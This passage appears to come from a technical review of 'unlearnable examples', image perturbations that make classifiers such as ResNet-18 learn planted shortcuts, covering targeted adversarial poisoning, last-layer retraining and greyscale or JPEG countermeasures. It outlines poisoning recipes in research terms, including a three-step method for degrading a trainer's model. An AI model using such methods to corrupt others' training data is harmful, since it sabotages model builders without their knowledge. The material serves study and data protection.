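With the pattern, the network gives "frog" a probability of 99.9%, so training barely corrects the other numbers. Without the pattern, it gives "bird" the highest probability, 22%, and "frog" only 10%. The content still favours "frog" more than any other class, but the offsets favour "bird" over "frog" by a larger amount.

A real network doesn't add up separate contributions so neatly, but it behaves similarly. When Liu and colleagues perturbed all the training images with their linear method, the network's predictions on clean test images were very uncertain and fell mostly into a few classes, such as car, bird and truck.

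A very weak signal can move accuracy away from 10%. Suppose there are no offsets, and the ten class scores vary independently across pictures, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Accuracy is then 13.4% if the correct class scores 0.2 higher than the others on average, and 6.1% if it scores 0.3 lower. Leftover traces of the object can easily explain the small advantage, but removing a pattern does not explain why the correct class would score lower than the others.

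### Cats called dogs

Adversarial perturbations can create this disadvantage because they contain features of other classes. In the version that Fowl and colleagues call class-targeted, the data owner pairs each class with a different one, such as dogs with cats, and perturbs the dog pictures until a network trained on clean images classifies them as cats. A new network trained on the perturbed pictures, which are still labelled "dog", learns to associate cat features with that label, so it classifies a clean picture of a cat as a dog.

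Fowl and colleagues checked this by comparing which classes the two networks confused. The new network mixed up exactly the pairs that the owner had chosen. In the untargeted version, the owner only pushes each picture away from its own class, and the wrong class can differ between pictures. Here too, the new network's predictions on clean images were distributed much like the first network's predictions on the perturbed ones.

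The effect occurs across several architectures. With untargeted perturbations, GoogLeNet scored 7.03%, DenseNet-121 7.16% and MobileNetV2 6.11%, although VGG19 stayed slightly above chance at 10.98%. With class-targeted perturbations, all five networks scored between 6.22% and 7.25%. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues later reported a similar score of 7.96% for adversarial perturbations.

A network that followed the swapped features on every test image would score 0%. If it followed them on 37.5% of the images and guessed on the rest, it would score 6.25%, but other mixtures would give the same score. The pattern of confusions is therefore better evidence for the explanation than the score.

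The traces also need to be strong enough. When the perturbation budget was halved to 4/255, ResNet-18 reached 40.14% test accuracy with untargeted perturbations and 23.79% with class-targeted ones. Liu and colleagues note that in earlier work an ordinary adversarial attack with 20 small steps failed to spoil training, while the 250 steps that Fowl and colleagues used were enough.

On the full ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, consistency matters much more than on CIFAR-10. Untargeted perturbations lowered accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%, but class-targeted ones lowered it to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suggest that the untargeted attack pushes pictures from many classes into the same few wrong classes, so the features do little to predict the label and the new network does not use them. An accuracy of 1.45% is still more than ten times the chance level of 0.1%, so consistently wrong features do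 not always push accuracy below chance.

### Whether the added features are real

Training on images with random noise did little harm, even though those images are unusual too. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that adversarial images are so unusual that nothing learned from them carries over to normal ones. The network also did learn from its training set, classifying 99.99% of the perturbed images correctly but only 6.16% of the same images without the perturbations.

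Fowl and colleagues then changed only the labels, giving each perturbed picture the class that the first network assigned to it. A dog picture with cat features, for example, was labelled "cat". A ResNet-18 trained on the relabelled pictures scored 75.69% on clean test images, compared with 6.25% when trained with the correct labels. The faint features must therefore have been informative about real cats.

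This experiment adapts one from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). The paper's central claim is that ordinary pictures contain non-robust features, which help predict the class of new pictures but can be reversed by a tiny change to the picture. A network trained only on such features can do well on the standard test set, even if the visible objects in its training pictures contradict the labels. Networks also use these features in normal training, where the visible features also predict the label.

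*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reproduces the good test performance but argues that the theory is incomplete, because only some adversarial changes add or remove features of the data. The others, which the paper calls adversarial bugs, only exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights.

The below-chance scores imply that a large part of the perturbations consists of features that real cats share, not just patterns that exploit blind spots in the first network's weights. A blind-spot pattern could still act as an arbitrary planted feature for the new network, which might then fall to chance on clean images. But it would not make the new network call clean cats dogs, because clean cats don't contain it.

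The relabelling result might not show that the pictures contained useful features, because the new labels come from a network trained on clean data and could pass on some of what it learned about the boundaries between classes. Fowl and colleagues tested this by training on SVHN digits labelled with the first network's CIFAR-10 predictions, which did not give comparable accuracy. This control is useful but not conclusive, since digits probably convey less of what a network has learned about animals than altered animal pictures do. The matching confusions don't have this problem, because the networks that produced them were trained on the original labels.

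### Moving a perturbation to another picture

Low accuracy on clean images doesn't prove that a network classifies by the perturbation. A direct test is to add perturbations to pictures they weren't made for, much as Shah and colleagues shuffled digits and vehicles. A network that relies on perturbations should classify a truck with a frog perturbation as a frog.

Liu and colleagues gave each image a perturbation drawn at random from the training set and counted how often the network's answer matched the perturbation's label. They ran this test on the training images and on clean test images. The test images are the stricter case because the network wasn't trained on them and can't have memorised them. A random perturbation belongs to the image's true class one time in ten, so a network that classified every object correctly and ignored the perturbations would score about 10%.

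The answers followed the perturbation on 96.36% of test images for their own method, 99.52% for autoregressive patterns, about 94% for synthetic blocks and 88.49% for NTGA, the method based on the neural tangent kernel. These networks recognise the patterns themselves, and the picture underneath seldom changes the answer.

Robust error-minimising noise is hard for this account to explain. It is made like ordinary error-minimising noise, but with an adversarially trained stand-in network. Liu and colleagues found that it lowered ResNet-18's clean test accuracy to 23.24%, about as low as several other methods did. Yet the network's answers followed the moved perturbation on only 17.97% of test images. The rate was almost the same on training images, 17.71%, so it is not low because the test images were unfamiliar.

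The network fitted its training images, so it must have used something in them that disappears both when the perturbation is removed and when the perturbation is added to a different picture. Perhaps the perturbation only works in combination with the picture it was made for, for example by strengthening details already there. If so, it is misleading to describe the useful signal as a separate pattern lying on top of the picture.

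A further test would be to move perturbations only between pictures of the same class. If a frog perturbation still produced the answer "frog" on other frogs, the network would be using a combination of frog content and frog noise. If it failed there too, the signal would depend on the individual picture, and the network might have memorised a large part of its training set.

### Why a few clean images prevent the collapse

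All these results come from training sets in which every image carries a perturbation. If even a tenth of the images are clean, the collapse mostly disappears. Yu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on mixtures of clean and perturbed images, and compared each result with training on the clean part alone:

| Share perturbed | Clean part alone | Plus synthetic blocks | Plus error-minimising noise | Plus adversarial perturbations |
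|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82.6% | 85.7% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| 80% | 86.5% | 86.3% | 86.8% | 88.2% |
| 50% | 92.4% | 92.9% | 92.8% | 92.2% |
| 20% | 93.9% | 94.0% | 94.1% | 93.7% |

A network trained on a mixture of clean and perturbed images does well largely because a small amount of clean data is enough for fairly high accuracy. The first 5,000 clean images raise accuracy from about 10% to 82.6%, and the other 45,000 add only 12 points. This works even if the network learns little from the perturbed images, as long as they don't stop it from learning from the clean ones.

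The loss explains why they do. At first, the network can reduce the loss on the perturbed images by learning the pattern, but this doesn't help with the clean images, which don't contain it. As before, an image's pull on the weights is roughly one minus the probability the network gives the correct class. Suppose this probability is 99.75% for the perturbed images and still only 10% for the clean ones. The pull is then 0.0025 for each perturbed image and 0.9 for each clean one. If 90% of the images are perturbed, they contribute 0.9 × 0.0025 = 0.00225 to the average pull, and the clean images contribute 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The clean images therefore account for almost 98% of the total, although they make up only 10% of the data.

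The network can learn from the clean images to use the object when the pattern is absent, and still use the pattern when it is present. Clean test images have no pattern, so the network classifies them by the object. This resembles a backdoor, which also leaves accuracy on clean images intact. A frog pattern on a truck would presumably still mislead such a network.

Liu and colleagues found the same thing at lower accuracies. With 90% of the images perturbed by their method, ResNet-18 reached 74.81%, compared with 68.78% when trained on the clean tenth alone. Elsewhere they report 76.97% for the same mixture, and their result for the clean tenth varies between 68.78% and 71.12% in different runs. Yu and colleagues got 82.6% from a clean tenth, so the training procedure matters a lot when there is little clean data.

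In both papers, the perturbed images helped a little at this extreme, so they are not completely unlearnable. Liu and colleagues found that some other methods gave a larger gain than their own. With adversarial perturbations, for example, accuracy rose from 71.08% to 80.40%. But clean images are far more useful. They found that adding 45,000 images perturbed by their method helped less than adding 5,000 new clean ones.

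### The argument from perpendicular gradients

Liu and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why perturbed images don't stop a network from learning from the clean ones. Let L_c be the average loss on the clean training images, L_u the average loss on the perturbed ones, α the perturbed share and η the step size. The gradient ∇L lists how much the loss changes with each weight. One step of gradient descent on the mixture changes the clean loss by approximately

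−η × [(1 − α) × ‖∇L_c‖² + α × ∇L_c · ∇L_u].

The first term is the progress from the clean images. The second is the effect of the perturbed ones, and it depends on the product of the two gradients. If they point in similar directions, the perturbed images help to reduce the clean loss. If they point in opposite directions, the perturbed images get in the way. Liu and colleagues assume that the gradients are perpendicular throughout training, so their product is zero and only

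−η × (1 − α) × ‖∇L_c‖²

remains. The clean loss then falls as if the network had trained on the clean images alone, but with steps that are smaller by a factor of 1 − α. If 90% of the images are perturbed, each step is a tenth as effective.

The algebra is correct, but it holds only to first order and for a single small step. Training takes thousands of steps, and the perturbed images also move the weights on each one. Even if this doesn't change the clean loss directly, it can move the weights to a point where the clean gradient is different. The result therefore doesn't show that the network ends up where it would have without the perturbed images.

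The assumption is also only partly true. Liu and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Before training, it was between 0.62 and 0.73 for all eight methods. In the first pass through the data, it was between 0.99 and 1.00 for five of them, including adversarial perturbations and autoregressive patterns. It was still 0.97 for autoregressive patterns in the fourth pass. It was not close to zero for every method until about the tenth pass.

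The gradients for a picture and its perturbed version point in much the same direction during the period when a network learns fastest. This could explain why perturbed images help a little in mixtures, and it fits with clean accuracy sometimes peaking early before it falls. But the measurements come from networks trained entirely on perturbed data. In a mixture, the clean and perturbed images are different pictures, and the clean ones keep changing the weights.

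Once the network has learned the pattern, the perturbed images have a very small loss and a very small gradient, so the product in the second term is close to zero whatever the angle between the gradients. The same conclusion may therefore hold without assuming that the gradients are perpendicular.

### When a whole class carries the pattern

A few clean images help only with the classes they belong to. Yu and colleagues perturbed every training image of one randomly chosen CIFAR-10 class and left the other nine clean. With synthetic blocks, the network correctly classified 2.7% of the test images from the perturbed class and 94.7% of the others. When they perturbed five classes, the figures were 2.9% and 93.2%.

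Overall accuracy is about 85% with one perturbed class and 48% with five. In the five-class case, half of the training images carry a pattern. When the same number of perturbed images is spread evenly over all ten classes, accuracy is 92.9%. Accuracy therefore depends on whether each class has some clean images, and the share of perturbed images in the whole dataset is a poor measure of this.

The 2.7% is well below 10%, but unlike with adversarial perturbations, this doesn't depend on swapped features. Suppose the perturbed class is birds. The network learns the other nine classes from their objects, because their pictures contain nothing easier to learn, and it learns to answer "bird" when the pattern is present. A clean bird picture lacks the pattern, so "bird" gets a low score. The other nine classes get scores based on real features, and at least one of these is nearly always higher.

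If this explanation is right, the network should also rarely call anything else a bird, because none of the test images have the bird pattern. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) reports that when either the bird class alone or several classes were perturbed, the network assigned images of the perturbed classes to other classes but seldom made the reverse mistake. When Liu and colleagues perturbed only the birds, the network was confident and accurate on the other classes and very uncertain about birds.

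This is the relevant case for someone who wants to keep their face out of a recognition system, because each person is a class. When Fowl and colleagues applied class-targeted perturbations to the photographs of selected people, accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%. The protection presumably works only if the model trainer has no clean photographs of them, since a few could be enough to teach the network their faces.

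### Attempts to do harm with part of the data

A data owner usually can't perturb every image that a model trainer collects, so researchers have looked for perturbations that still work when mixed with clean images. Some aim only to make the perturbed images useless for training. One example is the method in *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization*, which at most mixing ratios came closer than competing methods to the accuracy of training on the clean images alone. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) reports a slight drop below that accuracy when 10% to 30% of the images carry its perturbations, and a small increase at higher shares.

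Lowering accuracy substantially is much harder. As *Beyond Full Poisoning* explains, the training procedure reduces the loss on clean images, while the data owner wants the trained network to have a high loss on clean images of the same kind. The two objectives partly conflict. The proposed solution is to choose a bad network in advance and steer the training towards it:

1. Train a network on the clean images together with the owner's images, but give the owner's images random wrong labels. This produces a network with poor accuracy.
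2. Train a second network on the same clean images and the owner's perturbed images, with correct labels.
3. After each training step, adjust the perturbations so that the second network's weights move closer to those of the first.

The owner doesn't need the model trainer's own clean images for this and can use others of the same kind. Accuracy was 94.2% with clean data, 72.0% with 40% of the CIFAR-10 images perturbed, and 60.2% with 80% perturbed.

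However, these results depend on a perturbation budget of 25/255, about a tenth of the brightness range. With the usual 8/255, accuracy was still 90.9% when 80% of the images were perturbed. The larger budget alone isn't enough, since seven older methods, six of them using that budget, left accuracy between 86.4% and 93.8% with the same share of perturbed images. The method seems to improve on the older ones, but only when the changes are much larger than those usually considered imperceptible. A model trainer who collects images from several sources can also detect the perturbation by training a separate network on each source, because the network trained on the perturbed source does very badly.

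Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, report a large effect at the usual budget. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given kind of data:

average over images x of [1 − the probability of the most likely class given x].

The Bayes error is zero if every image clearly belongs to one class, and positive if some images could belong to several. Nobody knows the true class probabilities for photographs, so the method estimates them from the classes of other images. It uses a trained ResNet-18 to turn each image into a list of numbers, and gives more weight to images whose lists are more similar. It then changes the images step by step to increase the estimated Bayes error, which tends to move them towards other classes.

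When half of the CIFAR-10 training images carried these perturbations, accuracy on clean test images was 69.68%. Training on the clean half alone gave 91.16%, so adding the perturbed images lowered accuracy by more than 21 points. Adding images with error-minimising noise instead raised accuracy slightly, to 92.51%. If other groups can reproduce the drop, the gradients of clean and perturbed images can't be perpendicular in general, because the first set of perturbed images must have interfered with learning from the clean ones.

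The word "provably" in the title refers to a proof that the procedure does not lower the estimated Bayes error if its steps are small enough. The proof gives no guarantee about a trained network's accuracy on clean images. Clean test images don't carry the perturbations, so even the true Bayes error of the perturbed images would not limit accuracy on the clean ones.

The true Bayes error also probably did not rise much. The estimate for CIFAR-10 went from 5.65% to 24.53%, but a person can still recognise the animals in the perturbed pictures. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve, so it cannot be higher than that person's. The estimate therefore seems to measure how well one network's features separate the classes.

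A Bayes error of 24.53% would still allow about 75% accuracy, but a network trained entirely on the perturbed images scored only 28.12%, so something else must account for most of the drop. The perturbations may contain misleading features of other classes, as adversarial perturbations do. But this would not explain the result for the mixture. When Fowl and colleagues mixed adversarially perturbed images with an equal number of clean ones, accuracy was 92.20%, almost the same as the 92.48% from the clean half alone.

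## Whether the ignored features are missing from the network or only unused

When a network follows a planted pattern and its accuracy on clean images drops to about 10%, it is natural to say that it ignores the object. This can mean three different things:

- The object is unused: changing it doesn't change the network's answer.
- The object is unrepresented: nobody could tell what it is from the numbers that the inner layers compute.
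- The object is unlearned: at no time in training did the inner layers represent it better than they did with random starting weights.

Almost all the experiments so far test only whether the network leaves the object unused. Shah and colleagues, for example, shuffled the vehicles and recorded the outputs, which doesn't show whether the layers in between represent the vehicles.

Suppose the next-to-last layer computes two numbers for each picture: s, which is 1 if the frog pattern is present, and c, which is 1 if the picture contains the shape of a frog. If the last layer computes the frog score as 9s + 0c, the network represents the shape but doesn't use it, and c still shows whether the picture contains a frog. If c tracked the shape after three passes through the data but not after sixty, the network would have learned the shape during training, but the finished network would no longer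 represent it and so could not use it.

The invertible networks of Jacobsen and colleagues lose no information about the picture, so in a very weak sense they represent everything in it. Researchers therefore usually ask whether a simple model, fitted to the values in an inner layer, can identify the object.

### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a ResNet-18 takes 512 values that the rest of the network has computed from the picture and forms a weighted sum of them for each class. With ten classes, it has 5,130 adjustable numbers, out of about 11 million in the whole network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed replacing only this layer as a remedy for natural shortcuts. In their 2023 paper, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used the method to find out what networks had learned from unlearnable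 datasets:

1. Train a ResNet-18 on the perturbed images for 60 epochs (passes through the data), and save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, after each one.
2. Take a checkpoint, discard its last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Run 5,000 clean training images, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set, through the frozen part. Record the 512 values for each image, rescaled so that each value has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
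4. Fit a new last layer to these values and the correct labels.
5. Measure accuracy on the clean test images, and repeat for every checkpoint.

The same procedure gives 35.97% accuracy for a ResNet-18 with random weights. This is far above chance because random filters respond differently to different pictures, and the new layer learns from 5,000 correct labels. So only accuracy above 36% suggests that training on the perturbed images added something useful.

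| Training images | Clean test accuracy before retraining | Best accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbations | 7.96% | 69.99% |
| Random noise, class-wise | 10.03% | 66.79% |
| Autoregressive patterns | 13.77% | 58.73% |
| NTGA | 40.78% | 57.12% |
| One pixel per class | 15.35% | 47.70% |
| Synthetic blocks | 25.75% | 43.31% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 26.86% | 41.02% |
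| Error-minimising noise, sample-wise | 24.56% | 39.56% |
| None (random weights) | – | 35.97% |
| Error-minimising noise, class-wise | 14.49% | 34.09% |

Accuracy before retraining does not reliably predict accuracy afterwards. For example, adversarial perturbations give the lowest accuracy before retraining and the highest after it. With class-wise error-minimising noise, no checkpoint did as well as random weights, so training on these images made the network's internal activations less useful than those of an untrained network. Small gains over the baseline mean little, because each reported accuracy is the best of 60 checkpoints, selected on the test images.

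Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also point out that every trained network had a lower test loss after retraining than the untrained one, and take this as further evidence of useful features. But the untrained network's loss was 2.379, which is higher than the 2.303 that comes from giving all ten classes the same probability. Since that network was right 36% of the time, it must have been badly overconfident when it was wrong, and the trained networks' lower losses may mostly reflect less overconfidence.

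They conclude that unlearnable datasets may not protect the images in them. The practical danger seems small, because retraining the last layer takes 5,000 clean images, and training a whole network on that many clean images alone works about as well or better. The results are more interesting as evidence about what the network contains.

They also help explain why robust error-minimising noise has little effect when moved to another picture. If the network had combined the noise with real frog content, a new last layer should have been able to use that content. The new layer gained only five points over random weights, so it is a little more likely that the network memorised individual pictures.

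The mutual information that Zhu and colleagues estimate between clean and perturbed features doesn't show whether the network represents the object. The estimate is lower for adversarial perturbations (0.59) than for error-minimising noise (0.64), yet retraining recovers far more from the adversarial images. Even if a network's inner values change a great deal when the pattern is removed, they can still differ between frogs and trucks. Zhu and colleagues also found that the estimate falls further in deeper networks than in shallow ones, which shows that deeper networks amplify the pattern more, but not that they lose the object.

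### Features that appear early and then disappear

The checkpoints show two different courses of training. With class-wise random noise and autoregressive patterns, clean test accuracy rises in the first few epochs and then drops to about chance. The accuracy that retraining can recover also peaks early and then declines, so the 66.79% and 58.73% in the table come from networks that had barely started training. In these cases the network learned something useful about the object and then lost much of it, at least from the second-to-last layer.

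With adversarial perturbations and NTGA, recoverable accuracy rises throughout training while clean test accuracy stays low. For adversarial perturbations, recoverable accuracy is nearly 70% at the final checkpoint. The finished network therefore contains useful features, but its last layer connects them to the wrong classes.

Gradient starvation would explain why a network stops learning about the object, but not why it loses what it has already learned. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues think features of the synthetic noise gradually corrupt the weights. Weight decay could also contribute. With their settings, a weight that received no gradient from the loss would shrink to about 0.3% of its original size over the 60 epochs. But ResNet-18 rescales its filters' outputs, which would offset much of the shrinkage. Finding out whether weight decay contributes would require repeating the training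 without it.

The early peak also complicates the idea that the network learns the shortcut first and the object afterwards, if at all. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves for a simplified kind of data that, if the shortcut is strong enough, the part of a network that responds to it learns faster at the start than the part that responds to the core feature. But the slower part is still learning, and an epoch on CIFAR-10 has 391 steps at the batch size used here, so a network could make progress on both features before the first checkpoint.

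### Whether the recovered features come from the ignored object

The 69.99% for adversarial perturbations is the highest figure in the table but possibly the least relevant, because these perturbations contain real features of other classes. A network that labels cat features "dog" has learned to detect cats, and the new last layer only has to correct the label. The high accuracy doesn't show that the network represented the ignored object, the dog underneath.

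Random noise contains no features of any animal, so the 66.79% recovery from it is better evidence. Recovery from random noise exceeded the result for random weights on CIFAR-100 (47.41% against 8.13%), but not on the house numbers of SVHN (27.35% against 32.05%), where adversarial perturbations gave 87.06%.

The result for autoregressive patterns depends heavily on the network. A vision transformer recovered 60.53%, against 37.40% with random weights. VGG-16 gained barely a point over its untrained baseline, and GoogLeNet ended eight points below its own. The useful early features may be specific to some architectures.

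The new layer also learns from correct labels, and a network with random weights may be too weak a control for this. Any training on pictures could produce edge and texture filters that a new layer can use, even if the network learned them only to detect the pattern. A stricter control is a network that has learned the shortcut but has never seen the objects.

Kirichenko and colleagues ran this control on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half showed a handwritten zero or one, which served as the shortcut. The bottom half, which determined the label, showed a seven or a nine, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. They trained a ResNet-20 from random weights and then fitted a new last layer on held-out images in which every combination of halves was equally common. As a control, they trained another network on the top halves alone and gave it a new last layer in the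 same way:

| Bottom half | Control: network trained on top halves only | Network trained on both halves, digit always matching the label |
|---|---|---|
| Seven or nine | 92.5% | 99% |
| Coat or dress | 92.1% | About the same as the control |
| Car or truck | 61.4% | About the same as the control |

A network that had seen only zeros and ones could separate coats from dresses with 92% accuracy once it had a new last layer, so a similar score from the other network is no evidence that it had learned anything about clothes. Only the sevens and nines gave clear evidence of learning.

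The cars and trucks are closest to an ordinary planted shortcut, because the cue is simple and always right while the object is complicated. In this case there was no sign that the network had learned about vehicles. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compare their results only with random weights, so part of their gains could also come from general-purpose filters. Training a network on the noise patterns without the photographs, and then fitting a new last layer, would show how much of the gains do.

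### Birds, faces and textures

Kirichenko and colleagues report much better results for shortcuts that sometimes fail. When the digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of the stacked images, retraining brought accuracy close to that of a network trained without digits, for all three kinds of object. Accuracy was also higher than the control in every case. A few exceptions are evidently enough to make the network learn the object, though its last layer may still give the digit more weight.

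They found a similar result with photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. A ResNet-50 trained only on images where the background matched the bird classified 38.4% correctly in the group where it did worst. When they replaced the background with plain grey, the same network reached 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on birds against grey. The network could therefore recognise the birds even though it relied on the background.

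However, this ResNet-50 was pretrained on ImageNet, so it could already detect many features of birds before training on the waterbird images. The result shows that training on a perfect shortcut didn't destroy those features, but leaves open whether a network would learn them from such data.

Last-layer retraining works well as a remedy on the usual test sets, in which the shortcut has exceptions. It raised accuracy in the worst group from 74.9% to 92.9% on the birds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on hair colour in celebrity faces. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tried the method on medical data and found that it can help the worst group but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations.

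Retraining only the last layer is also limited when the preference lies deeper in the network. When the shape and texture of a picture conflict, an ordinary ImageNet network classifies it by shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by training only a new last layer on pictures whose original textures had been replaced. Training the whole network on those pictures gives 81.4%.

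### What training suppresses

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) compared trained and untrained networks. Each picture showed one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. In one experiment, shape and colour both determined the label perfectly. Hermann and Lampinen then froze the network and fitted linear models to the values in several layers, to see how well these models could identify each feature.

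After training, colour could be read from the network almost perfectly. Shape was much harder to read, and in two layers of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, it was harder to read than before training. When shape and texture both determined the label, training favoured shape and suppressed texture in the same way. Training had therefore suppressed a feature that predicted every label correctly, much as class-wise error-minimising noise left ResNet-18 worse than random weights.

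Hermann and Lampinen also found that networks preferred the features that were more readable before training, with colour first, then shape, then texture. Measuring readability helps avoid the circularity in "networks prefer simple features", because anyone can do it before training, in the architecture they plan to use. However, this result covers only three features.

Another experiment used lists of 32 zeros and ones. Half of each list contained a feature that a linear model could read, and the other half contained one that required an XOR-like combination of inputs. The network preferred the easy feature even when it was right only 80% of the time and the difficult one was right 90% of the time. The difficult feature could be read reliably from the last hidden layer only when the network used it, and non-linear models read it hardly any better than linear ones. In this experiment, the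 unused feature seems to have been missing from the network.

However, a linear model could still recover a single input from the unused half with about 80% accuracy. The network had kept some information about the separate inputs but not the combination that mattered. A network trained on photographs might similarly keep the edges and colours of a frog but nothing that distinguishes frogs as a class.

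### Distinctions that the shortcut leaves open

A shortcut can also make some distinctions between objects unnecessary and leave others essential. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a network to classify pictures as automobiles, cats, dogs or trucks, with the digit 1 added to automobiles and cats and the digit 2 to dogs and trucks. In training, the network had to use the picture to tell a vehicle from an animal, but it didn't have to tell a cat from a dog because their digits differed.

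In the test set, every object appeared with each digit. The trained ResNet-18 classified 99.73% of the pictures with a 1 as automobile or cat, including almost every dog with a 1 as a cat. Its accuracy was 49.24%, but it put 96.83% of the pictures in the right broad group, vehicle or animal. Du calls this hierarchical simplicity bias, because the network seems to work like a decision tree that tests the simplest feature first and uses a more complex one only when the simpler one doesn't settle the class.

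With a new last layer, accuracy rose to 68.12%, compared with 87.75% for a network trained on the pictures without digits. These figures mean that, among pictures placed in the right broad group, the networks chose the right class about 70% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The network therefore only partly represented the distinction between cats and dogs, and perhaps only through general-purpose filters, which Du did not control for.

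Du suggests that information about the object may be lost in the intermediate layers and argues that last-layer retraining doesn't capture everything a network can do with the object. A poor result from a linear model could mean either that the information is gone or that it is there in a form that no weighted sum can use.

The ignored feature may also be present in an earlier layer. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) fitted classifiers to earlier layers and found that these often generalise much better to shifted data than classifiers on the next-to-last layer. A possible reason is neural collapse, in which training pulls the values for all images of a class towards their average in the last layers. If every frog picture carries the same pattern, the collapse would favour the pattern's contribution and discard the differences between frogs. The 34.09% for class-wise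 error-minimising noise could therefore underestimate what the whole network retains.

### Networks that start with useful features

Pretraining lets researchers test what happens when a network already represents the object well. *When Priors Backfire* took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and continued training all its layers on clean and unlearnable versions of CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean test images was 84.10% after training on clean data, 61.82% with error-minimising noise and 54.20% with synthetic blocks. The two unlearnable results are much higher than is usual for networks trained from random weights. Accuracy fell steadily as the researchers replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones.

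A network may use the object despite the pattern if the object is easy to read from the start. This fits Hermann and Lampinen's finding about untrained networks, though here earlier training, rather than the architecture, makes the object easy to read. But these networks were trained with a step size of 0.001, a hundredth of the initial step size in the checkpoint experiments, and the smaller steps may also have helped the useful features survive. Earlier training on clean CIFAR-10 did not protect a network from Wu and colleagues' planted pixels.

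Networks don't always keep relying on their pretrained features when a planted feature is available. The same paper presents class-wise perturbations designed against pretrained networks. If a frog picture gets the truck pattern, for example, the method adjusts the pattern until a pretrained network classifies the picture as a truck despite the frog. Training on images with these perturbations reduced the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.40%. Because all the layers could change during training, we can't tell from this figure alone whether the network lost its features for recognising frogs or only stopped using them.

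## What removing the shortcut from the images reveals

A model trainer who suspects a planted colour pattern can convert the training images to greyscale. Researchers mostly test such countermeasures to find out how well perturbations protect data, but the results also help identify the shortcut. If removing one property of the training images restores accuracy on clean images, the networks trained on the untreated images were relying on that property.

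A new network trained on the treated images regained the accuracy, so the object was still learnable from those images. This result doesn't show that the first network had learned anything about the object, a question that last-layer retraining addresses.

A failed test is harder to interpret. Suppose a pattern has a colour part and a brightness part, and either is enough to identify the class. Greyscale conversion removes the colour part, so the new network uses the brightness part. Accuracy stays low even if the first network relied mostly on colour.

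### Colour and fine detail

Greyscale conversion replaces the red, green and blue values of each pixel with one weighted average, usually about 0.30 × red + 0.59 × green + 0.11 × blue. A pattern that raises red by 8 steps and lowers green by 4 changes this average by less than a tenth of a step, so it practically disappears, while a pattern that raises all three values by 8 also raises the average by 8.

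JPEG compression mainly removes fine detail. *Shield* (2018), which used it against adversarial examples, explains why it can also remove perturbations. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Convert the picture into one brightness channel and two colour channels.
2. Divide each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and describe each block as a sum of wave patterns that range from coarse to fine. A number called a coefficient gives the strength of each wave.
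3. Round each coefficient to a multiple of some step size. The steps are generally larger for finer waves and for lower quality settings.

If the step is 40, a coefficient of 15 rounds to 0. Fine waves are weak in the smooth parts of a photograph, so the coefficients of a faint, fine-grained pattern there often round to 0 too.

Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with both treatments. The table gives accuracy on clean test images in per cent, and the number after "JPEG" is the quality setting:

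| Training images | Untreated | Greyscale | JPEG 90 | JPEG 50 | JPEG 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.45 | 88.84 | 90.99 | 87.87 | 83.90 |
| Error-minimising noise | 24.82 | 89.15 | 25.75 | 55.12 | 80.94 |
| Synthetic blocks | 23.92 | 82.79 | 26.17 | 34.72 | 79.34 |
| NTGA | 30.22 | 70.55 | 41.57 | 63.48 | 74.64 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 23.24 | 69.35 | 67.21 | 82.85 | 82.79 |
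| Autoregressive patterns | 17.57 | 38.38 | 53.53 | 86.53 | 83.35 |
| Adversarial perturbations | 19.11 | 19.38 | 20.10 | 78.69 | 83.14 |
| Perturbation-Induced Linearization | 12.87 | 17.01 | 35.26 | 50.87 | 76.71 |

Converting the images to greyscale makes error-minimising noise harmless, so its signal was largely in colour. But the conversion makes no difference to adversarial perturbations, so their brightness component is enough to act as a shortcut. JPEG compression at quality 50 removes most of the effect of adversarial perturbations, which suggests that they depend on fine detail. The patterns that Liu and colleagues made with a linear classifier also have enough signal in brightness to act as a shortcut, and some of that signal is coarse enough to survive moderate compression.

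Greyscale conversion only partly restores accuracy when the images contain autoregressive patterns. Each colour channel has its own pattern with its own local rule, and the conversion adds the three patterns together. The sum generally breaks all three rules, so none of the matching 3-by-3 filters gives zero on it. Applying the three filters one after another would still give zero, but this is equivalent to a single 7-by-7 filter, which is probably harder to learn. Liu and colleagues also randomly reordered the colour channels, which leaves each pattern intact but moves it to another channel. Accuracy was then only 14.25%, which fits this explanation.

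Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024) point out in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* that JPEG results locate the shortcut less precisely. JPEG rounds coarse waves as well as fine ones, and it treats colour differently from brightness. The recovery with error-minimising noise at low JPEG quality may therefore come from lost colour information rather than lost detail.

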